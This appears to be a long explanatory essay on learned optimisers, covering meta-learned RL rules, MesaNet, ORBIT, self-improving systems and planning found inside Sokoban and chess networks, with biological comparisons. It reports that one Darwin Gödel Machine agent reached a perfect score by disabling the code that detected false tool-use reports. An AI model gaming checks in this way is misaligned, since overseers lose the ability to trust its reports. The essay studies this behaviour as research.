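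With the meta-network frozen, Disco57 trained new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and beat every published method in the comparison. It was competitive on the survival game Crafter. On the dungeon game NetHack, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without any rewards or subtasks designed for that game. A second rule, Disco103, was learned from 103 environments. It was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison, including games not used to train either rule. The wider range of training environments probably helped, though the second run also used nearly twice as much computation.

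The unlabelled predictions often rise sharply just before a large reward, and they help to forecast how varied the agent's own actions will be. The standard methods lack these signals. The meta-network also uses later predictions to set earlier targets, which means the outer loop rediscovered bootstrapping, a technique first invented by human designers.

### Smaller budgets and new partners

Gaspard tested Disco103 with small agents and only 4 million steps of training per game. The Atari agents read the game's memory instead of its images. For comparison, he trained agents with DQN, a human-designed method. He also trained a new meta-network, GREMLIN, on 16 artificial games whose rules came from random neural networks. The table gives the average final scores of five agents, and higher is better.

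| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. It was developed using agents that learned from images and trained for far longer, so its advantage on the large benchmarks may depend partly on those benchmarks having similar conditions.

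GREMLIN shows more clearly how much of a learned rule's benefit carries over to other tasks. On four random games unseen in training, its rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six games in the table, the rule closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. The rule therefore helped outside its training family, but much less than inside it. These results come from a single training run that used a tiny fraction of DiscoRL's experience, and longer training or more varied games might narrow the difference.

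A different problem arises for learned rules when other agents are learning too. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train one member of a team while its partner also learned. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But the trained agent did slightly worse with the partner's original, untrained version, scoring 0.12 lower than at the start.

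Human-designed methods can have the same problem. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by a standard method scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained by Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li found that the standard agents had learned rigid habits that made them collide with partners who moved differently. A team score can therefore reward a habit that works with only one partner, and the outer loop cannot detect this unless it also tests the agent with others.

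### More levels inside a language model

Some researchers now build several speeds of learning into the model itself. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model and its training as a set of nested optimisation problems, ordered by how often each part updates. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones, responds to every new token, while the stored parameters stop changing after training. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

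Their design, Hope, fills the gap with memory blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while the slow ones keep information for longer. Another part of Hope learns how to modify itself. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in language modelling, learning new material without losing old skills, and using information from long texts.

Their definition of an optimisation problem is very broad. Many training methods use momentum, a running average of recent gradients, which makes each step less erratic. If *m* is the average and *g* the latest gradient, the update can be

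$$m\leftarrow m-(1-\beta)(m-g)=\beta m+(1-\beta)g$$

The momentum update is one step of gradient descent on half the squared distance between *m* and *g*, with step size 1 − β, so momentum can count as a second level of optimisation. But it doesn't compare alternative plans. *Nested Learning* is good evidence that several update speeds can help a model, but not all of its levels are inner optimisers in the strict sense.

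MesaNet comes closer. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *MesaNet*, built a language model whose layers solve a small optimisation problem at every token. Each layer turns the text so far into pairs of inputs *k* and outputs *v*, then finds the linear rule Φ that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. In simplified form, it computes

$$\Phi_t=\arg\min_{\Phi}\sum_{i\le t}\lVert\Phi k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\text{a penalty on large }\Phi$$

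Earlier designs took roughly one step towards this minimum for each new token, whereas MesaNet's solver continues until it is very close. For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 5) and Φ is a single number, the best value, ignoring the penalty, is (1×2 + 2×5)/(1² + 2²) = 2.4. A layer that starts at 0 and takes one step per pair, with step size 0.1, would reach only 1.12.

The outer loop is ordinary training on text, which uses the error in predicting the next token to adjust how the layers form the pairs. In models with up to about a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent models, especially when the task needed information from much earlier in the text, but it required more computation for each token. The designers chose the inner objective here, though similar optimisers can arise without anyone designing them.

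### ORBIT

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents ORBIT, a method for training language models to learn from their own failed attempts. The model gets three attempts at a puzzle whose hidden details, such as the map of a maze, stay the same. A record of earlier attempts remains in its input. The model's parameters do not change between attempts, so any improvement must come from in-context learning.

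The outer loop scores each run by the number of successes across its three attempts. It compares several runs of the same puzzle and makes the choices in above-average runs more likely. If four runs have 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes, the average is 1.5, so the run with 2 successes gets an advantage of +0.5. This advantage applies to every choice in that run, including moves in a failed first attempt that revealed where the walls were. Training that scored each attempt separately would give those moves no credit for the later successes.

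Lin and colleagues trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Blackjack and the word game Wordle, and tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, then a leading OpenAI model, on the two test games. It did much better than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. Larger models gained more from ORBIT than smaller ones.

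The test games were new to the model, but one was similar to a training game. Wordle and Mastermind both require the player to infer a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, so some of the improvement may come from a strategy the games share. The maze is a stronger test of general learning. The experiments covered only three attempts per puzzle, because the record of attempts had to fit in the model's limited input.

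### AI systems that improve AI systems

DiscoRL uses calculus to work out how to change the update rule. Other systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use a language model to propose edits to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the edited programs, and the best ones become starting points for more edits.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one calculation used in training the company's Gemini language models by 23%, which shortened the whole training by about 1%. Judging by these figures, the calculation took up roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even a large gain in one component may make little difference to the whole system.

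Researchers also use language models to find new learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve produced an algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. The algorithm adjusts how much weight it gives to past results according to how unstable they have been, and it beat the leading human-designed versions. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms. There was very little evidence on how such methods compare with older ones until Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several against each other in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

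*DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks for systems of this kind and withholds some of the tests. In one experiment, a further process improved the instructions for an AI, which used them to design an algorithm that trained a network to play a game. The instructions that the process developed on a single task mention two Atari games and recommend a network width of 128 to 192. They look more like notes on those games than general advice on designing algorithms. An extra level can overfit just as a lower one can, and it needs varied tasks of its own to avoid this.

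*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that improves itself more directly, by editing its own code. The system keeps a collection of past versions, picks one to produce a modified copy, and tests the copy on programming problems. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and procedures around it.

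In the same experiments, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version gamed the score, getting a perfect result by disabling the detection of false reports instead of fixing the problem. The outer loop had selected for the score, and the agent could change the code that the score depended on. Keeping the evaluator outside the agent's reach would have blocked this method, but it would not help with a flawed test that an agent can satisfy without touching the evaluator.

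### Whether the gains build on each other

If better AI systems design still better ones, progress depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round. Suppose the first round makes a system 10% more effective. If every later round also adds 10%, the system is 6.7 times as effective after 20 rounds. If each round adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. AlphaEvolve creates a feedback loop because the programs it improves help to train the models it uses, but the resulting 1% saving in training time is by itself far too small to drive rapid growth.

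Wider measures of progress do show an acceleration. OpenAI published a record of how well its base models, the versions that have only learned to predict text, predict unseen code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, calculated from this record that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual relationship between computation and error would suggest a slowdown. AI may well have contributed to the acceleration, since it does a growing share of the research at such companies. But the error would also fall faster if people found better methods or data, so we cannot tell from the trend how much of the gain came from AI improving AI.

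### What people still design

Automated search has taken over parts of the design, but people still decide most of what it can change. For DiscoRL, *Paper Notes* lists as human choices the agent's architecture, its conventional predictions, the form of the loss and the method for improving the meta-network. Even Gaspard's random games had a human-designed structure, and he kept only those on which a conventional learner beat simple patterns of action. People also choose the outermost score, such as reward, match wins or solved programming problems.

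Adding levels does not reliably help. Jaderberg and colleagues gave their capture-the-flag agents a memory with two speeds and found that adding more speeds made little difference. In ORBIT and DiscoRL, the designers added a level to address a specific weakness, such as models that failed to learn from earlier attempts. An outer loop that can only adjust numbers inside a fixed design cannot add a level when one would help.

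Loops that rewrite code have more freedom. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent attempted each programming problem in a simple way, but some later versions generated several solutions, ranked them and submitted the best. This is an inner search in the strict sense, with explicit candidates and a standard for choosing among them. The designers built the outer loop and the programming test, but the system added the inner search itself because it raised the score.

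## Optimisers found inside trained neural networks

The inner search in the Darwin Gödel Machine was easy to recognise because the agent wrote it in ordinary code. Gradient descent produces only a large set of numbers, from which researchers have to work out what the network computes. They have done this in most detail for small models that learn from examples in their input, a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, and a chess network, none of which had a search programmed into it.

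### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An attention layer updates each token's list with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that match it better. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

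Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3 without a partner. One way to fill the gap is to fit a rule *y* = *wx* to the pairs. The fit starts from *w* = 0 and lowers half the mean squared error over the *N* pairs:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size η = 0.4 changes the weight by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i=\frac{0.4}{2}\,(2\times1+4\times2)=2$$

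The weight is now 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

An attention layer can get the same answer without calculating the weight. It multiplies each example's *x* by the query, 3, to measure how well they match. It then multiplies the result by the example's *y*, adds up the products and scales the total by η/*N*, which is 0.2.

| | Gradient descent: *y* × *x* | Attention: *y* × (*x* × 3) |
|---|---|---|
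| Pair (1, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Pair (2, 4) | 8 | 24 |
| Sum | 10 | 30 |
| Sum × 0.2 | 2 (the weight) | 6 (the prediction) |
| Weight × 3 | 6 (the prediction) | |

The two columns show the same sum, except that attention multiplies by 3 at the start and gradient descent multiplies by 3 at the end. The layer is "linear" because it uses the matches unchanged, whereas standard attention first applies softmax, a function that exaggerates the differences between strong and weak matches.

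### What training produced

The construction shows only that a layer could work this way. To find out whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on new problems at every training step. Each problem had its own random linear rule and, in most experiments, ten examples. The trained layer's predictions on 10,000 further problems were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent.

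Two different methods can give similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the parameters. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained parameters with those of the construction, and the averaged parameters worked as well as either set alone. When they drew inputs from a different range than in training, the trained layer's errors also changed in the same way as those of gradient descent.

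Both methods got much worse on larger inputs, and the example shows why. A step size of 0.4 is exactly right for the inputs 1 and 2. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) follow the same rule, but for them the same step size gives a weight of 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4, so the prediction for 3 is 12 instead of 6. Training sets the step size, and a single layer cannot adjust it to the examples it receives.

A stack of layers can take several steps of gradient descent. With a step size of 0.2 in the original example, the weight goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the prediction for 3 goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The trained models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer to reduce the error faster. Models with standard softmax attention matched the construction less well.

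### From regression to predicting the next item

Like the maze network, these models were trained directly on problems that reward learning from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained models to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models train. In the simplest case, the next item was the current item *s_t* multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so memorising old ones did not help. The researchers hypothesised that the model fits a linear rule to the sequence so far by reducing the squared error of its predictions, as MesaNet's layers do by design.

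Models with one linear attention layer learned to perform almost exactly one step of gradient descent on this error. The parameters of deeper linear models were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each part of an attention layer.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small, usually linear models that read some quantity from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. The probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if each layer improved the prediction. In standard Transformers, the first layer combined each item with the one before it, which produced the pairs that the later layers needed. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer Transformer fell in almost the same way as that of seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict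 well, not to imitate the Transformer.

The learned algorithm also did poorly when the researchers gave the trained models a list of separate examples, in the order *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on. The models still paired every item with the next one, so they tried to predict *x*₂ from *y*₁, which was unrelated. A list of *n* examples therefore gave them *n* − 1 false pairs as well as the *n* real ones. Their errors rose briefly before falling, and never got as low as they could have. The inner objective had matched the outer one throughout training, but it no longer matched the task when the form of the data changed. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training an extra marker to put between the examples.

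### Optimisation or memory

The squared-error formula is an unusually complete description of an inner objective, but a one-layer model can also be described in other ways. When the weight starts at zero, the model has no earlier prediction to compare with the answers, so it only adds up products of inputs and outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that this is also an old rule for storing associations in a memory. One could therefore describe the sum as either an optimisation step or a memory lookup, and the predicted output would be the same.

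Deeper models are a better example because their later steps depend on the errors left by earlier ones. But these models still improve a single candidate over a fixed number of steps. They do not list alternatives and choose among them as a chess program does, and their inner objective concerns only prediction accuracy.

The result also depends on the data. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer linear model that predicts the next item of a sequence. They proved that the trained model performs one step of gradient descent if, for example, the numbers in the first item vary independently around zero. But one step may not be enough to learn the sequence. If those numbers follow a normal distribution, the model's prediction is on average one fifth of the true value, however much of the sequence it has seen.

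The cause is again that one step size has to work for every sequence. The ideal step for a number *x* is 1/*x*², but training produces a compromise, which is small because overshooting on large numbers causes the largest errors. For long sequences, the compromise is the average of *x*⁴ divided by the average of *x*⁶, which is 3/15, or one fifth, for a standard normal distribution. The problem disappears if each sequence starts with a single non-zero number of fixed size, because one step size then suits them all.

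Zheng and colleagues also proved that the model does not learn plain gradient descent if every sequence starts with the same list of ones. In their simulations, it learned something closer to a modified version that takes steps of different sizes in different directions.

### Whether language models do the same

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested in their first paper that large language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. One rival explanation is the *induction head*, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier token like the current one and copies what followed it. Researchers have found evidence of induction heads in language models. In the 2023 experiments, the later attention layers behaved almost linearly when the items were long lists of numbers, which counts against copying in those models.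 But exact repetitions are much more common in text than in sequences of random numbers, so copying may be more useful in language models.

Zheng and colleagues list another possible explanation, that the model infers which familiar topic or task the text belongs to. A model shown English words with their French equivalents has already learned both languages, so the examples may only indicate that the task is translation. The gradient-descent account also has difficulty explaining why reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, since the sum in the table is the same whichever pair comes first. Gradient descent in context is well established for small models on artificial data, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

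### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. This makes Sokoban a better test of planning than predicting a sequence of numbers.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 1.3 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 board. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It had three layers that ran three times before each move, with a memory that carried over to the next move. Its designers gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure.

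The 2024 study distinguishes a *plan*, a sequence of future actions, from a *search*, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. It found strong evidence that the network had a plan. A probe could predict how the boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the activations that the probe read could change the moves. The plan also improved with time. When the researchers gave the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels. Without this extra time, it often walked in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so.

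The evidence that the network searched was much weaker. The researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations. The benefit of extra time was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

### How the routes form

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached the opposite conclusion after examining the same network's parameters. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board. The researchers inspected every channel and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the planned routes. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right when it gets there. The network builds a route as follows:

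1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Small grids of parameters called kernels do this by copying a mark to the neighbouring square. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, the negative numbers spread back along it and weaken it, which lets another route develop.
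4. Where routes compete for the same square, each direction suppresses the others, and the strongest soon wins.
5. Other channels pick out the next move at the player's position.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later steps. The long-term channels are not part of the competition, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another down across it later.

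In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the "right" and "down" channels, both routes remained.

They ran a similar test of how the network prunes bad routes. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target hit a wall and weakened, and a route that worked replaced it. When the researchers changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

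### Testing the account

The researchers also tested how much the network relies on these channels for memory. At each move, they erased what certain channels had kept from earlier moves but let those channels respond to the current board.

| Channels erased | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
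| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels. But the other channels also matter a little, so the labels do not perfectly separate planning from the rest of the network.

In another test, the researchers edited the channels to change the network's next move. Editing the channels for box and player movement worked in 88.1% of cases. The success rate was lower, at 82.5%, with the best probe from the earlier study, probably because that probe also relied on channels that only correlated with the plan.

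The account also helped the researchers get the network to solve a much larger board. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on a 40 by 40 level, which has 16 times the area, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Based on the proposed mechanism, the researchers made a small change, strengthening the kernels that maintain and extend routes. They also replaced the final layers, which accept only one size of board, and the network then solved the level. The paper's main text says that they multiplied the kernel parameters by 1.4, but its more detailed description gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

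Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. In the original network, the competition between directions appeared in the first 1% of training. So gradient descent seems to find this method reliably, at least with this design.

### What the Sokoban search scores

Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network an agentic mesa-optimiser, meaning one that acts on its surroundings, but they don't regard learning a linear rule in context as agentic. The network comes close to searching, as the 2024 study defines it. It develops several partial routes, abandons those that fail and selects among the rest. Unlike a chess program, it doesn't score complete routes and then compare the scores. The same activations store a route and determine how strongly it competes, so a route's strength serves as a rough measure of its value.

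That measure differs from the outer objective. Training deducts 0.1 points for each step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it grows every route at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

The researchers tested this by planting two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, because extending it in a straight line made it stronger at the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The inner standard is therefore closer to choosing the route that connects first and strongly than to choosing the one with the fewest steps.

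In ordinary play the two standards nearly always agree, because every route starts from nothing, so the mismatch is harmless. It is still a real example of a proxy inside a trained network.

The account is still incomplete. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers cannot explain when it switches. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square can also change the network's plan for no obvious reason.

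### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone. It has 109 million parameters, processes each position in a single pass and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even without the search, its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2,600, which is very strong.

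The network learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. It might have learned rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight", or learned to do some of the looking ahead itself.

Jenner and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network did not. Their results therefore concern positions where looking ahead is especially likely to help, and may not apply to ordinary positions.

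The researchers also used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network stopped favouring the right move, those activations must have carried important information. This works well in Leela because the network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

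The destination of the player's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching that square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle apart from h4, g6 and the altered square (or their equivalents) reduced the log odds by only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

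The researchers also traced how this information moves between squares. One *attention head*, a component that passes information from some squares to others, often carried it from the later move's destination to the first move's. Cutting this link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect. Other heads pass information between squares that are one knight, bishop or rook move apart. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about that piece's future position, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

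A probe could read the destination of the player's second move from the chess network's activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe achieved only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't working out the move by itself.

### More moves and two lines of play

These results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but a network can follow one line of play without searching. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

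Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela gave two good first moves a probability of about 50% each. Patching the destination of one first move made the network favour the other. Patching the destination of a later move in one line often had the same effect, so the later moves of both lines seem to influence which line Leela chooses.

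Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead. A probe could read the destination of the seventh move, counting both players' moves, slightly better from the trained network than from a random one, though its accuracy was low. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carried information back from the fifth move, but its role depended on the type of puzzle. It mattered most when a checkmate was coming and when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved. Another head was more active in longer puzzles without a checkmate. A general search would treat these cases more alike. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

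Nobody has isolated the standard Leela uses to choose between lines. It might be the chance of winning, the presence of a checkmate pattern or a mixture of many such signs. The network has a separate output that estimates whether the player will win, draw or lose, but these experiments do not show that the network calculates such an estimate for each line before choosing a move. Leela was trained to match the results of an earlier search, so it may instead have learned which moves that search favoured, without any single measure of a good position.

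### Planning inside language models

Language models can write out plans, and researchers have also looked for plans that a model forms before it writes them down. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because a model that has chosen its next rhyme can prepare for it at the start of the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. The other models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer of rhyme information to the line break.

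The choice between *a* and *an* provides an even simpler test. A model must write "an" before "umbrella", so it has to choose the noun before it writes the article. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models have internal features that represent the coming noun. Strengthening these features made the models much better at writing "an" where it was correct but had almost no effect on "a", probably because "a" is more common and a model can usually get it right without planning. Such features were rarely active in smaller models, but many were active in the model with 14 billion parameters.

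*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) examines how many steps ahead a language model can learn to plan in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down. Models learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested, but still surprisingly few steps. When training included shorter problems alongside the harder ones, even small models could plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. The main obstacle is therefore training that rewards only complete solutions, rather than the design of the network.

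A model that prepares a rhyme or a noun in advance has a plan in the sense of the Sokoban study, but it may have only one. None of these results shows a language model comparing several hidden plans, or identifies a standard it would use to choose among them. They therefore provide little evidence about whether such a model has an inner objective.

### Reading an objective from a network

A network could store an inner objective as an explicit score for each candidate, or the objective could be implicit in how the candidates compete. Researchers look for a score because a probe might be able to read it. The 2024 Sokoban study looked for one and found none. The later analysis suggests that the network has no separate record of a route's value because the route's strength decides the competition. Failing to find a stored score is therefore weak evidence that a network has no inner objective.

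A probe might find a concept such as "winning" in a network whose choices do not depend on it, just as most of the models in the rhyme experiment contained information that they did not use at that point. To show that the choices do depend on the concept, researchers have to change the activations and check that the choices change as predicted.

The planted routes in Sokoban are the best model for such a test. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a maze with a blue door and a red chair to separate objectives that agree in training. The Sokoban researchers created a similar disagreement inside the network, in a situation that ordinary play would hardly ever produce. But they could do this only because they knew where the network stored its routes and how to insert a new one. Even after examining all 96 channels, they could not interpret 21 of them. Nobody has a comparable map of Leela, which has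 over 80 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, or of a large language model.

Where such a map exists, researchers can also use it to predict how a network will behave outside its training. In Sokoban, the kernels that start a route from a target respond to the colour that marks targets on the board. In every training level, pushing a box onto a square of that colour earned a point. If a new level used the colour for a square that earned no points, the network would presumably still plan a good route to it and push a box there.

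## Observations from biology: development, homeostasis, immunity and brains

Natural selection changes a species over many generations, but the bodies it has produced adjust much faster. Biologists can study these adjustments by damaging or altering one part of an animal and watching the result, much as researchers edited the Sokoban network. Only some of these adjustments involve search.

| Process | Typical timescale | What changes | Type |
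|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Days to years | Number, kind and position of cells | Stored solution, with some feedback control |
| Improvement of antibodies | Weeks | Antibody genes in certain immune cells | Search by mutation and selection |
| Temperature control | Minutes | Sweating, shivering and blood flow | Feedback controller |
| Learning from reward | Seconds to months | Connections between neurons, and their activity | Trial and error |
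| Planning | Seconds or longer | Activity of neurons | Search |

### Growing a body

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes development as a complex hardwired programme that gives more than 99% of people the usual pairs of eyes, lungs and legs. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* closely fits this description, because it develops by carrying out a stored solution, as a beaver does when it builds a dam. Its cells divide in almost the same sequence in every individual, and the adult hermaphrodite has 959 body cells. If a researcher kills one cell of the embryo with a laser, the worm usually lacks whatever that cell would have produced.

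Other animals can correct mistakes in their development. In 2012 the biologists Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin induced facial defects in frog embryos and measured the tadpoles as they grew. Over the first few months, the misshapen jaws and gill arches became more normal in shape and position. They moved differently from the same parts in healthy tadpoles, so they were not following a fixed set of movements. The researchers suggested that each structure measures its position relative to nearby organs and adjusts accordingly.

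Levin calls this kind of correction goal-directed because the tissue reaches the same form from different starting points, though a ball also reaches the bottom of a bowl from any side. Flatworm experiments in his laboratory bear on whether the term is justified. A piece cut from the worm normally regrows a head at one end and a tail at the other. After a short treatment with a chemical that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells, some pieces grew a head at each end. When researchers cut these two-headed worms again weeks later, in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although their genes had not changed.

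Levin interprets this to mean that the worm stores a target form, which the treatment rewrote. A chemical or electrical circuit with two stable states, like a light switch, could produce the same result without storing a description of a worm. On either account, the worm does not compare possible bodies and choose the best. Regeneration therefore has a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one, and the results can be explained without a search.

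### Evolution inside a lymph node

The immune system has to deal with microbes that none of the animal's ancestors met, so a stored list of responses would not be enough. It improves its antibodies through a small-scale version of evolution called affinity maturation. Antibodies are proteins that stick to particular molecules, and each of the immune system's B cells makes one kind. During an infection, B cells whose antibodies stick at least weakly to the microbe gather in temporary structures in the lymph nodes, where they repeat three steps:

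1. The cells divide, and an enzyme introduces errors into their antibody genes. It changes about one DNA letter in 1,000 per division, roughly a million times the normal rate.
2. The cells use their antibodies to capture pieces of the microbe. Stickier antibodies generally capture more.
3. Other immune cells, called helper T cells, signal to the most successful B cells to survive and divide again. Many of the rest die.

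The relevant parts of the genes have about 700 letters, so a cell acquires about 0.7 changes per division. Each letter can change into three others, so any particular change occurs about once in 3,000 divisions. A few thousand cells can therefore produce most single-letter changes in one or two rounds. At the normal mutation rate, one particular change would take about 3 billion divisions.

In a standard experiment, immunologists inject mice with a small molecule called NP. A single mutation makes one common antibody bind NP about ten times as strongly, and cells with this mutation come to dominate the response within a few weeks. Over a whole immune response, binding strength often increases 10-fold to 100-fold, and sometimes more than 1,000-fold.

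Affinity maturation meets the lenient definition of an optimiser because many real candidates exist and the better ones multiply, although no cell compares them or represents the standard. The animal's offspring inherit the machinery for improving the genes but not the improved genes themselves, just as the organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation did not inherit their parents' learned settings.

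The standard is also a proxy, because B cells compete to capture pieces of the microbe, whereas natural selection favours animals that survive infection. An antibody may stick tightly to a part of a virus where it does not block infection, and some mutations produce antibodies that attack the body's own tissues. Jefferson Foote and Herman Eisen argued in 1995 that there is also a limit to how much stickiness helps. Once an antibody holds on for longer than the cell takes to swallow what it has captured, holding on longer brings the cell no advantage.

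### Keeping warm

Affinity maturation takes weeks, but a body can overheat in minutes. A 70-kilogram adult warms by 1 °C for about every 245 kilojoules of heat retained. If no heat escaped, the body's resting output of about 100 watts would warm it by 1 °C in 41 minutes, and hard exercise producing 800 watts of heat would do so in 5 minutes.

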